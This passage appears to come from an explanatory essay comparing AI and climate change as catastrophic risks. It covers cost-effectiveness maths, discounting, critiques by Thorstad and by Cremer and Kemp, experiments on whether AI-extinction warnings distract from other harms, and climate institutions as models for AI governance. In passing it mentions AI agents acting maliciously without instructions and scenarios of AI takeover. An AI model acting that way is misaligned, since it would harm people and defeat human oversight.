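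These objections are fair, but Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI ends the dangerous period, for instance by helping a single authority manage every other risk. That version of the hypothesis matters most for comparing AI with climate change. If transformative AI arrives around 2038, the dangerous period might last decades instead of centuries. But AI could also prolong it by making new weapons easier to invent.

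### Three alleged mistakes

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that longtermists inflate the value of their work in three ways.

The first is to focus on cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time over a very long future, instead of the risk in each century. Nick Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10^16 more lives over the next billion years, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would be worth 10^8 lives. But for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving those ten million centuries, the risk per century must be only about two in a million. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists' estimates for this century, and people today have little control over the risk in distant centuries.

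Ignoring background risk is the second mistake. A program that prevents an engineered pandemic saves less if something else soon kills everyone anyway. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what a $250 billion program would achieve if it cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. Thorstad recalculated the cost for each of their three estimates of that risk. These are the results for one of them:

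| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18–50 |
| 20% total risk per century, cut lasts for good | $7,100–20,000 |
| 20% total risk per century, cut lasts one century | $35,000–100,000 |
| 1% total risk per century, cut lasts one century | $1,800–5,000 |

Good global health programs save a year of life for about $100, so they go from looking worse than the biosecurity program to looking far better. The table includes the value of future lives but leaves out the separate argument that preventing catastrophes is worthwhile for the sake of people already alive.

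The third mistake is to assume that the population will grow to whatever size resources allow. The philosopher William MacAskill pictures five million groups of ten billion people still to come. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project only two or three such groups, because they expect birth rates to settle below the level that keeps the population stable. Thorstad accepts that such long projections are uncertain, but thinks even moderate confidence in this one should greatly reduce the expected number of future people.

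*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that even a small chance of a vast future is enough to make preventing a catastrophe very valuable. If there is a 10% chance that a nearly risk-free state is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after avoiding one particular catastrophe, the value of preventing that catastrophe falls by a factor of only 100. That reduction hardly matters if the future could hold 10^52 people. A 1% chance that people choose to expand as far as they can would reduce the value by only another factor of 100.

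The mathematics of this reply is sound. Suppose someone gives 99% probability to a constant 20% risk and 1% to a two-century time of perils, after which the risk falls to 0.01%. A 10% cut is then worth 0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v, or about 1.7v, and 94% of that comes from the unlikely scenario. The case now depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. A commenter on the reply adds that donors would now have to believe people can build technology that eliminates nearly all other risks, and many don't.

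How far the number of people can be reduced without undermining the reply also depends on the starting number. Three separate reductions by a factor of a million would leave 10^34 of the 10^52 people, but less than one of Bostrom's 10^16.

### When smaller catastrophes last

The models so far treat extinction as the only loss that lasts. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, ask whether the population would really recover after a disaster that some people survive. They compare the percentage of lives lost in the long run with the percentage lost at the start:

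L = long-run loss / initial loss

For extinction, both losses are 100% and L is 1. If a disaster kills half of humanity and the population soon recovers, L is close to zero. If the population stays at half its former size, L is also 1.

Three standard population models give different answers:

- In the **Malthusian model**, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, so they have more children until the population recovers.
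- In the **social determinants model**, custom determines family size. Survivors have as many children as before, and the population stays permanently smaller.
- In the **Barro-Becker model**, parents weigh the benefits of children against their cost. A labor shortage raises wages, which makes children more affordable but also makes time spent on them more expensive. With Alexandrie and Eden's inputs, a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people leads to an even larger percentage loss in the long run.

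Only the Malthusian model clearly supports recovery, and it fits modern societies poorly because birth rates have fallen as people have become richer. It could become relevant again if groups with high birth rates came to dominate or if machine workers multiplied until they ran short of energy.

Whether economic models predict a recovery also depends on the kind of disaster. A pandemic leaves factories and farms standing, while a war can destroy them as well as kill people. If a nuclear war killed half the people and destroyed half the capital, survivors would have the same wages and wealth as before. The models would then predict no rise in birth rates and no recovery.

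By the same logic, saving a life can permanently enlarge the population if the person also has enough capital. Alexandrie and Eden combine $5,000 for malaria nets with $40,000 of investment. They calculate that $100 spent this way would add 2.75 × 10^11 lives over the whole future, about 1,000 times a published estimate for biosecurity. The estimate depends on the Barro-Becker model holding indefinitely, and they warn readers not to take the number literally.

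Their more general conclusion, that other work can match extinction prevention, is more plausible, but it depends on the assumption that governments already divide their spending so that an extra dollar does equal good for people alive today, whichever disaster it addresses. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's estimates suggest that governments spend far too little on the worst catastrophes, even if only people alive today count. If so, preventing extinction could still be the better use of money when L is the same.

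### Discounting

An analyst might give future benefits less weight because people may be richer later, so an extra dollar will help them less, or because the analyst values welfare less simply for coming later. Most longtermists accept the first reason and reject the second.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (*Risks*, 2025) estimates the benefit of halving all human-made extinction risk from 2026 to 2125. It assumes that humanity could last another 1.6 million years and initially applies no discounting. Using a range of expert estimates of the risk, it finds that halving it would add 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival. With a steady population of 8.4 billion, that is 296 to 412 billion years of life.

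The result barely changes if humanity can last only 10,000 years, which surprised the researchers. This is because, under the constant-risk formula, halving the risk for a century is worth f × v = 0.5 × 100 years = 50 years, however long the future could be. The highest risk estimates give less than 50 years because humanity might not survive long enough to benefit from the later years of the effort.

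The money values are less reliable, because the article gives the benefit as $1,315–1,831 trillion in one paragraph and $3,582–4,988 trillion in the next. Multiplying the years of life by the article's figure of $13,138 per person per year gives about $3,900–5,400 trillion, which is closer to the second range.

The model also fails at ordinary discount rates. Any rate above 0.0001% a year makes the benefit negative at some levels of risk, which the researchers call unreasonable and blame partly on how they cut off the future at 1.6 million years. They therefore test only tiny rates, and find that higher ones reduce the benefit. A simpler formula shows what ordinary rates would do:

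Y ≈ 1 / (R + d)

Y is the expected number of future years after discounting, R is the annual extinction risk and d is the discount rate. If the risk is 0.1% a year, Y is about 1,000 years with no discounting, 91 with a discount rate of 1% and 32 with a rate of 3%. Extinction risk lowers Y in the same way as a discount rate, so someone who thinks the risk is high gives the far future little weight, even if they value all generations equally.

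### Caution and overconfidence

Expected value treats a certain gain of one basis point as equal to a 10% chance of gaining ten. A cautious donor may disagree, but how caution affects the ranking depends on what the donor wants to avoid.

Some donors mainly want to avoid doing harm. Suppose the invented AI safety program has a 75% chance of removing ten basis points and a 25% chance of adding ten, perhaps because its research makes dangerous systems easier to sell. On average it removes five. If the donor counts harm double, its score falls to 0.75 × 10 − 2 × 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and a resilience program that reliably removes four becomes the better choice.

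Other donors care most about avoiding the worst futures, whoever prevents them. They give extra weight to outcomes such as extinction, which makes work on existential risk look better compared with malaria nets.

Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, can also move AI safety up or down the ranking. If nobody knows whether a safety program works, an ambiguity-averse donor will prefer a program with a better record. But if nobody knows whether the risk from AI is 1% or 30%, the same donor may plan for 30% and spend more on reducing it.

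Even a donor who follows expected value should distrust the highest estimate in a ranking. Suppose ten programs each remove four basis points of risk, but the estimates of their effects have random errors with a standard deviation of two. The highest estimate will be about seven on average, because the top-ranked program is usually one whose effect was overestimated. Alexandrie and Eden cite a 2011 essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, on why people should not take expected value estimates literally even when they are unbiased.

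One correction is to move each estimate toward the result of a typical program:

E = m + (x − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

Here x is the original estimate, m is the average effect of similar programs, s is how widely their true effects vary, and e is the typical error in the estimate. Suppose m = 2 and s = 1. The AI program's estimate is 5 with an error of 2, so its corrected estimate is E = 2 + 3 × 1/5 = 2.6. The resilience program's estimate is 4 with an error of 1, so its corrected estimate is E = 2 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, which moves it ahead of the AI program. If both estimates were equally uncertain, the correction would shrink them without changing their order.

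### The order of AI, climate and resilience

The hypothetical AI safety and resilience programs were nearly tied, so a small change in the assumptions can reverse their order. It would take a much larger change to rank climate work above AI safety, which removed 1,000 times as much existential risk per dollar in the comparison based on Ord's estimates.

| Assumption | AI safety and resilience | AI's lead over climate |
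|---|---|---|
| Risk stays high for good | Same order | 1,000 times |
| AI soon ends the time of perils | AI gains | More than 1,000 times |
| Only 25 billion people are still to come | Resilience gains | About 400 times |
| Population never recovers from mass death | Resilience first | About 140 times |
| 3% discounting; climate catastrophe 60 years after an AI one | AI gains if its danger comes first | About 6,000 times |
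| Harm counts double and AI work may backfire | Resilience first | About 500 times |
| Correction for uncertain estimates | Resilience first if AI's estimate is less certain | Depends on the errors |

If risk stays high, the ranking stays the same because every basis point of risk reduction loses the same proportion of its value. But the long-term benefits then matter less relative to helping people now, which favors resilience and climate programs that also prevent ordinary disasters.

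If only 25 billion people are still to be born, extinction would mean the loss of about 33 billion lives, including those of people alive today. A 10% risk from AI is then an expected loss of 3.3 billion lives. Ord's 0.1% risk from climate change is an expected loss of 33 million, and a 1% chance of a climate-driven nuclear war that kills five billion people adds 50 million. The AI risk is therefore about 40 times as large as the climate risk, instead of 100 times.

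If the population never recovers, that nuclear war permanently removes about 60% of humanity. A 1% chance of it is then as bad as a 0.6% chance of extinction, which raises the climate risk from 0.1% to 0.7%. Resilience work also becomes more valuable, since a food program that saved an extra 1% of humanity in a disaster with a 2% chance of happening would be worth two more basis points. It would then remove six basis points of risk for $100 million, compared with five for AI safety.

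None of these changes puts climate first by itself. Without recovery, AI leads by a factor of 140. If climate advocacy also multiplies each dollar's effect by 100, as some climate donors hope, that lead falls to a factor of 1.4, which is too small to settle the ranking when the inputs are this uncertain.

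## Whether AI and climate change belong in one framework

All these tests change the inputs to a comparison between AI and climate change. Some critics object to the comparison itself and think the two problems don't belong in one framework. "One framework" can mean three different things:

- **A shared scale** expresses both risks in the same unit, such as the chance that 10% of humanity dies, so that a funder can compare them.
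- **A shared causal model** traces how both hazards combine with wars, food shortages and weak governments to produce a catastrophe.
- **A shared approach to governance** uses the same kinds of institution for both, such as scientific panels and treaties.

An analyst can accept one of these and reject another. For example, someone might want a causal model that covers both AI and climate change but expect that a treaty designed for emissions would fail for AI.

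### The values built into the scale

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the field's most influential work takes a "techno-utopian approach". This combines transhumanism and total utilitarianism with strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. They find this approach in Bostrom's papers and, in a more moderate form, in Ord's *The Precipice*. They think few people hold all three views, and cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

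Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can still be right, but they object that these values determine what counts as a catastrophe before anyone has studied a hazard. Bostrom's definition, for example, puts a fair society that lasts a billion years without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

Ord's definition refers more vaguely to humanity's potential. He proposes that people first reduce existential risk to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient worldwide discussion of what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't protect their potential before they have decided what it is. They accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction, but say people disagree much more about questions such as how much technological progress to give up for safety.

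This objection is strong against a scale that measures lost potential but much weaker against one that measures deaths. In the earlier comparison, AI's risk of causing an existential catastrophe was 100 to 10,000 times that of climate change, but its risk of killing 10% of humanity was only 2 to 10 times as high. The choice of values therefore explains most of the difference, but not all of it.

Cremer and Kemp also criticize the methods behind the numbers. They think it is easier to tell a complete story about AI killing everyone because so little evidence constrains it. Climate scientists have much more data, which rules out many stories. An analyst looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone will therefore tend to favor the more speculative hazard.

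Expected value calculations can make this worse. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a risk should pass a minimum plausibility test before anyone spends much on it.

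Pascal's mugging is a good reason to distrust calculations that depend on 10^52 future people. It has less force against the main AI estimates, because a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe matters even if the stakes aren't astronomical. Cremer and Kemp object that those estimates are doubtful. Their objection is weaker now than it was in 2021, because AI agents have since acted maliciously without instructions, although the last steps to a takeover remain speculative.

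They propose four remedies:

- study the risk of catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of the far future
- state moral and factual assumptions openly
- adopt methods from climate science and disaster research
- bring a wider range of people into the field, and put its policy proposals before citizens' assemblies

The first three would improve almost any comparison of AI with climate change. The case for the last rests partly on research suggesting that diverse groups solve problems better than uniform ones. Cremer and Kemp also expect ordinary citizens to block extreme proposals, such as sacrificing a billion living people to very slightly improve the odds of an intergalactic future.

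A citizens' assembly might be poor at finding neglected problems, since few people may have heard of a danger that few people study. It seems better suited to deciding which outcomes matter and how much risk to accept. For instance, citizens could choose whether to measure severity by deaths or by lost potential, and forecasters could then estimate the probabilities.

### When the hazard is only part of the cause

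Kemp calls the question of whether climate change is an existential threat "not sensible", because "no single hazard is an existential risk". Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, reject the question for three reasons. First, risk is a matter of probability, so the question can't be answered with a yes or no. Second, climate change is not one uniform process, since it affects different populations in different ways. Third, they consider the term "existential risk" too vague to settle the question.

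They would instead ask how much climate change adds to the risk of a specific outcome, such as human extinction or the collapse of industrial society, in a particular kind of world. Warming of 3 °C might be manageable if countries cooperate and people trust their institutions, but it could be catastrophic in a world of conflict, deep inequality and mass-produced autonomous weapons.

AI and climate change can be parts of the same disaster. In Kemp's scenario of extinction after 2075, energy-intensive machine learning systems contribute to warming, and deepfakes spread disinformation in the countries that later go to war. A framework that lists AI and climate change as separate risks would have no obvious place for this scenario.

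An example with invented numbers shows why the kind of world matters. The table gives the risk of a global collapse this century:

| World | Without further warming | With 3 °C of warming | Added by the warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| Divided | 1% | 4% | 3 points |

The same warming adds 30 times as much risk in the divided world as in the cooperative one. In the divided world, preventing 3 °C of warming would reduce the risk by 3 points. If the warming happened anyway, making that world cooperative would reduce the risk by 3.8 points. The best remedy for climate risk might therefore be better international relations, which would also help with AI. An analyst who studied each hazard separately could miss this.

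This is a strong argument for a shared causal model, especially if AI does its damage gradually. It is weaker for a rapid takeover, because a superintelligence that could defeat every defense might also succeed in a cooperative world. A cooperative world might decide not to build one, as Kemp could reply, but the people deciding would still need to know which systems were dangerous, and they could not learn that from research on floods or harvests.

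### Why budgets force a comparison

Funders have to weigh AI against climate change, even if critics decline to rank them. If a foundation divides $100 million equally between the two because it considers them impossible to compare, it has still given each the same weight. Cremer and Kemp partly accept this, writing that if society wants to direct money to the most important risk, the field needs a "more evidence-based, replicable prioritisation procedure".

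Risks that interact can still be measured on a shared scale. If the divided world in the table has a 30% chance, 3 °C of warming adds an average of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.97 percentage points of risk. If the chance is 10%, it adds 0.39 points. The estimate of climate risk depends heavily on a political forecast, so an analyst should report both. This doesn't answer Kemp's complaint that such probabilities have little basis, but a funder who ignores them will still act on some guess about the future.

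Beard and Kemp suggest the minimax principle as one way to choose under uncertainty. A decision-maker following it picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst famine would kill two billion people without a grain reserve and one billion with it, the principle favors the reserve, and nobody has to estimate how likely the famine is. The principle is much less helpful for choosing between AI and climate work. If extinction remains possible whichever program a donor funds, the worst outcome is the same for both, so the donor needs probabilities to choose.

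#### Harm that the threshold leaves out

Cremer and Kemp object that extreme concern with existential risk makes other catastrophes look unimportant. Bostrom, for example, warned against spending on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Such neglect affects climate change more than AI because much of the harm from fossil fuels is already happening and falls below most thresholds for existential risk.

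Air pollution is the clearest example. Kemp cites an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels caused 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. At that rate, the deaths would total 10% of today's population in about 81 years. Cutting emissions would prevent many of these deaths, though they are not part of climate risk. Most analysts of global catastrophes would leave them out because they happen steadily rather than in one event.

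The three invented programs show how much this omission can matter. The climate program spends $1 billion to remove 0.1 basis points of existential risk. If an existential catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves about 83,000 of the people alive today on average. If the program also cut deaths from fossil fuel pollution by 1% for 20 years, it would save about two million more people, and the cost would fall to roughly $470 per life. The AI safety program removes five basis points for $100 million, or about $24 per life. Counting the pollution deaths therefore reduces AI safety's advantage in cost per life from a factor of 500 to about 20.

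The 1% cut is a generous assumption, and the calculation ignores future generations. It still shows that a shared scale can include present harm if the analyst counts lives as well as existential risk. The objection is a good reason to report both results, but analysts can still compare AI with climate change.

### Who acts in humanity's name

Some political objections concern what governments might do with the idea of existential risk. In 2020, Nathan Sears proposed treating human survival as a matter of security, much as governments treat national survival. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) welcome the attempt to define the idea but worry about its possible consequences.

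Hobson and Corry draw on securitization theory, which explains how political leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to the existence of something valued. A threat to a nation is usually fairly direct, whereas existential risks can be distant and uncertain. If governments treated every such risk as an emergency, the emergency might have no clear limits or end. Hobson and Corry fear that powerful states could then pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They add that earlier ideas of humanity excluded people labelled savages.

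Cremer and Kemp call the abuse of emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex". One of their examples is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecution. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which death tolls were higher where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. The study doesn't establish that these provisions caused the additional deaths, because governments may use more powers when a response is already going badly.

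Responses to both AI and climate change could create risks of their own. Fear of AI could be used to justify constant surveillance, and a climate emergency could lead a few governments to spray particles into the stratosphere without other governments' consent. These are objections to certain remedies, and they don't make either hazard less likely. An analyst can include them by estimating how much risk a proposed remedy would create. The IPCC already considers such "response risks" alongside hazard, vulnerability and exposure.

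Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies than monitor everyone who might misuse them. They cite the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research after the United States tried to extend the monsoon during the Vietnam War. A ban on some kinds of AI might be harder to enforce. Governments would need to check for hidden development and to limit the inspectors' powers.

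In *Calamity Theory*, Woods and Schuster criticize the field for omitting, among other things, the catastrophes of colonialism. A people can lose most of its members, its land and its way of life while humanity survives. Some of these losses were enormous even by the field's own standards. Estimates of deaths among Indigenous people in the Americas after 1492 run to around 50 million, which would have been roughly 10% of the world's population.

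A 10% threshold could therefore include that catastrophe, although an analyst would have to treat more than a century of epidemics, war and forced labor as a single event. A test based on humanity's long-term potential would probably exclude it. Huggel and colleagues ask for whom a risk is existential, which would include smaller losses too.

### Whether AI warnings distract from other problems

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ..." (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

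The statement mentioned nuclear war but not climate change. This only loosely matches rankings like Ord's, which gives both a 0.1% risk. The statement also used "such as" to introduce pandemics and nuclear war as examples, so we can't conclude that the signatories considered climate change less important.

In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. But people can agree that AI should be a priority without wanting it to come before anything else.

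Critics objected that the warnings would take attention from more urgent problems. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argued that people and institutions have limited attention, and they expected the focus on extinction to distract from AI's present harms and from problems outside AI, including climate change. *Big bang, low bar* describes a *Nature* editorial that made a similar case about present harms.

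#### What the experiments tested

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 different people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks from AI, a second about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

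The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. "Clear effect" means the result remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
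| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only one rating fell, and the drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

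This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about biased algorithms or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a participant can rate every problem as serious, while a legislature has limited time to divide among bills. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at the political evidence and also finds the distraction argument largely unsupported. It points out that climate summits focus on global warming and give less time to habitat loss and air pollution, so an AI summit that emphasizes global dangers is not unusual.

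#### The missing test for climate change

The experiments can't show whether warnings about AI reduce concern about climate change. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about the importance of other societal issues, but the article doesn't report the answers. No published experiment appears to have tested the effect directly.

The closest evidence comes from research on the "finite pool of worry", the idea that concern about one threat leaves less for others. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites studies in which worry about climate change fell during the COVID-19 pandemic and armed conflicts, but it calls the overall evidence mixed. Pandemics and wars disrupt daily life much more than headlines about AI do, so AI warnings probably have a smaller effect on worry about climate change.

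Researchers may have less attention to spare than the public does. Jehn and colleagues found that publications on pandemics rose in 2020, while output in every other part of the field fell or stayed level. They suggest that people who had worked on other catastrophic risks switched to COVID-19. A sudden increase in AI funding could similarly draw researchers away from climate catastrophe. Because so few people study climate catastrophe, losing some of them would matter more than a small change in public opinion.

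A better experiment would have participants read headlines about AI extinction or something unrelated, then divide $100 between AI safety, climate work and other causes. If the AI headlines raised the amount given to AI safety by $5, researchers could see whether that money came from climate work or from other causes.

### Climate institutions as models for AI

Governments founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess climate research, signed a framework treaty in 1992 and adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an AI body similar to the IPCC. AI governance has already borrowed parts of climate governance. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to publish a yearly assessment of AI. Like the IPCC, the panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

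Voluntary AI commitments also resemble the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own emissions target. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set their own limits on acceptable risk.

#### What a panel can and cannot copy

The IPCC has made it much harder for governments to deny the basic science, and an AI panel could be useful in the same way. But Beard and Kemp warn that the IPCC's consensus rules tend to produce conclusions that nobody objects to, which is a poor way to explore extreme risks. They also give four reasons why researchers have neglected catastrophic warming:

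- The Paris targets of 1.5 °C and 2 °C drew research toward lower temperatures.
- Extreme warming and its knock-on effects are harder to study.
- The fossil fuel industry's attacks on climate science encouraged researchers to be cautious.
- Many people feared that talk of disaster would make the public give up, although the evidence for this is mixed.

An AI panel could have similar problems. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment range from 0% to 70%, even excluding the most extreme answers, so readers would learn very little from a statement that all of them could sign. The panel could instead publish the whole range, with the strongest reasons for the high and low estimates. If a treaty limited how capable AI systems may be, researchers would still need to study what happens if a developer exceeds the limit.

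AI and climate change also differ in who can gather the evidence. Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air. Kemp describes how fossil fuel companies suppressed their own climate research, but independent scientists could still establish that the planet was warming. Outsiders can't study an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them. An AI panel would therefore need access to the companies' models and test results, because it could miss the most dangerous systems if it reviewed only published papers.

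Speed is another difficulty. The IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments began to appear eight years apart, in 2013 and 2021, and AI can change drastically in that time. Yearly reports are a sensible adjustment, but treaties are harder to speed up. The Paris Agreement came 27 years after the IPCC's founding. If a comparable AI agreement came 27 years after the 2025 AI panel, it would arrive in 2052, 14 years after Ord's median date for transformative AI.

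#### Partial agreements

A climate treaty can do a lot of good without including everyone. If the countries that produce 90% of emissions stopped emitting, they would prevent most future warming. But an AI treaty that covered 90% of developers could fail completely if one of the others built a system that took over. Partial coverage would still help with less extreme dangers, such as biased or unreliable products.

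Only a small number of companies can build the most capable AI systems, which is an advantage for regulators. Responsibility for climate change is also more concentrated than it seems. Kemp writes that ten emitters account for over 75% of historical emissions. Regulators might therefore achieve more in both cases by focusing on the largest producers than by asking billions of people to change their behavior. But large producers can resist regulation, as the fossil fuel industry has for decades.

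The incentives may differ more than the earlier comparison of a coal-burning country with an AI company suggested. Kemp rejects the usual view that each country loses by cutting emissions before the others do. A country that burns less coal gets cleaner air, whatever its neighbors do, and may depend less on imported fuel. Slower AI development could also bring immediate benefits, such as less surveillance and disinformation, but much of the benefit would go to the public, while the company that slowed down could lose customers to a competitor that didn't. Voluntary targets therefore suit cutting emissions better than slowing AI, because AI developers would need some assurance that their competitors were slowing down too.
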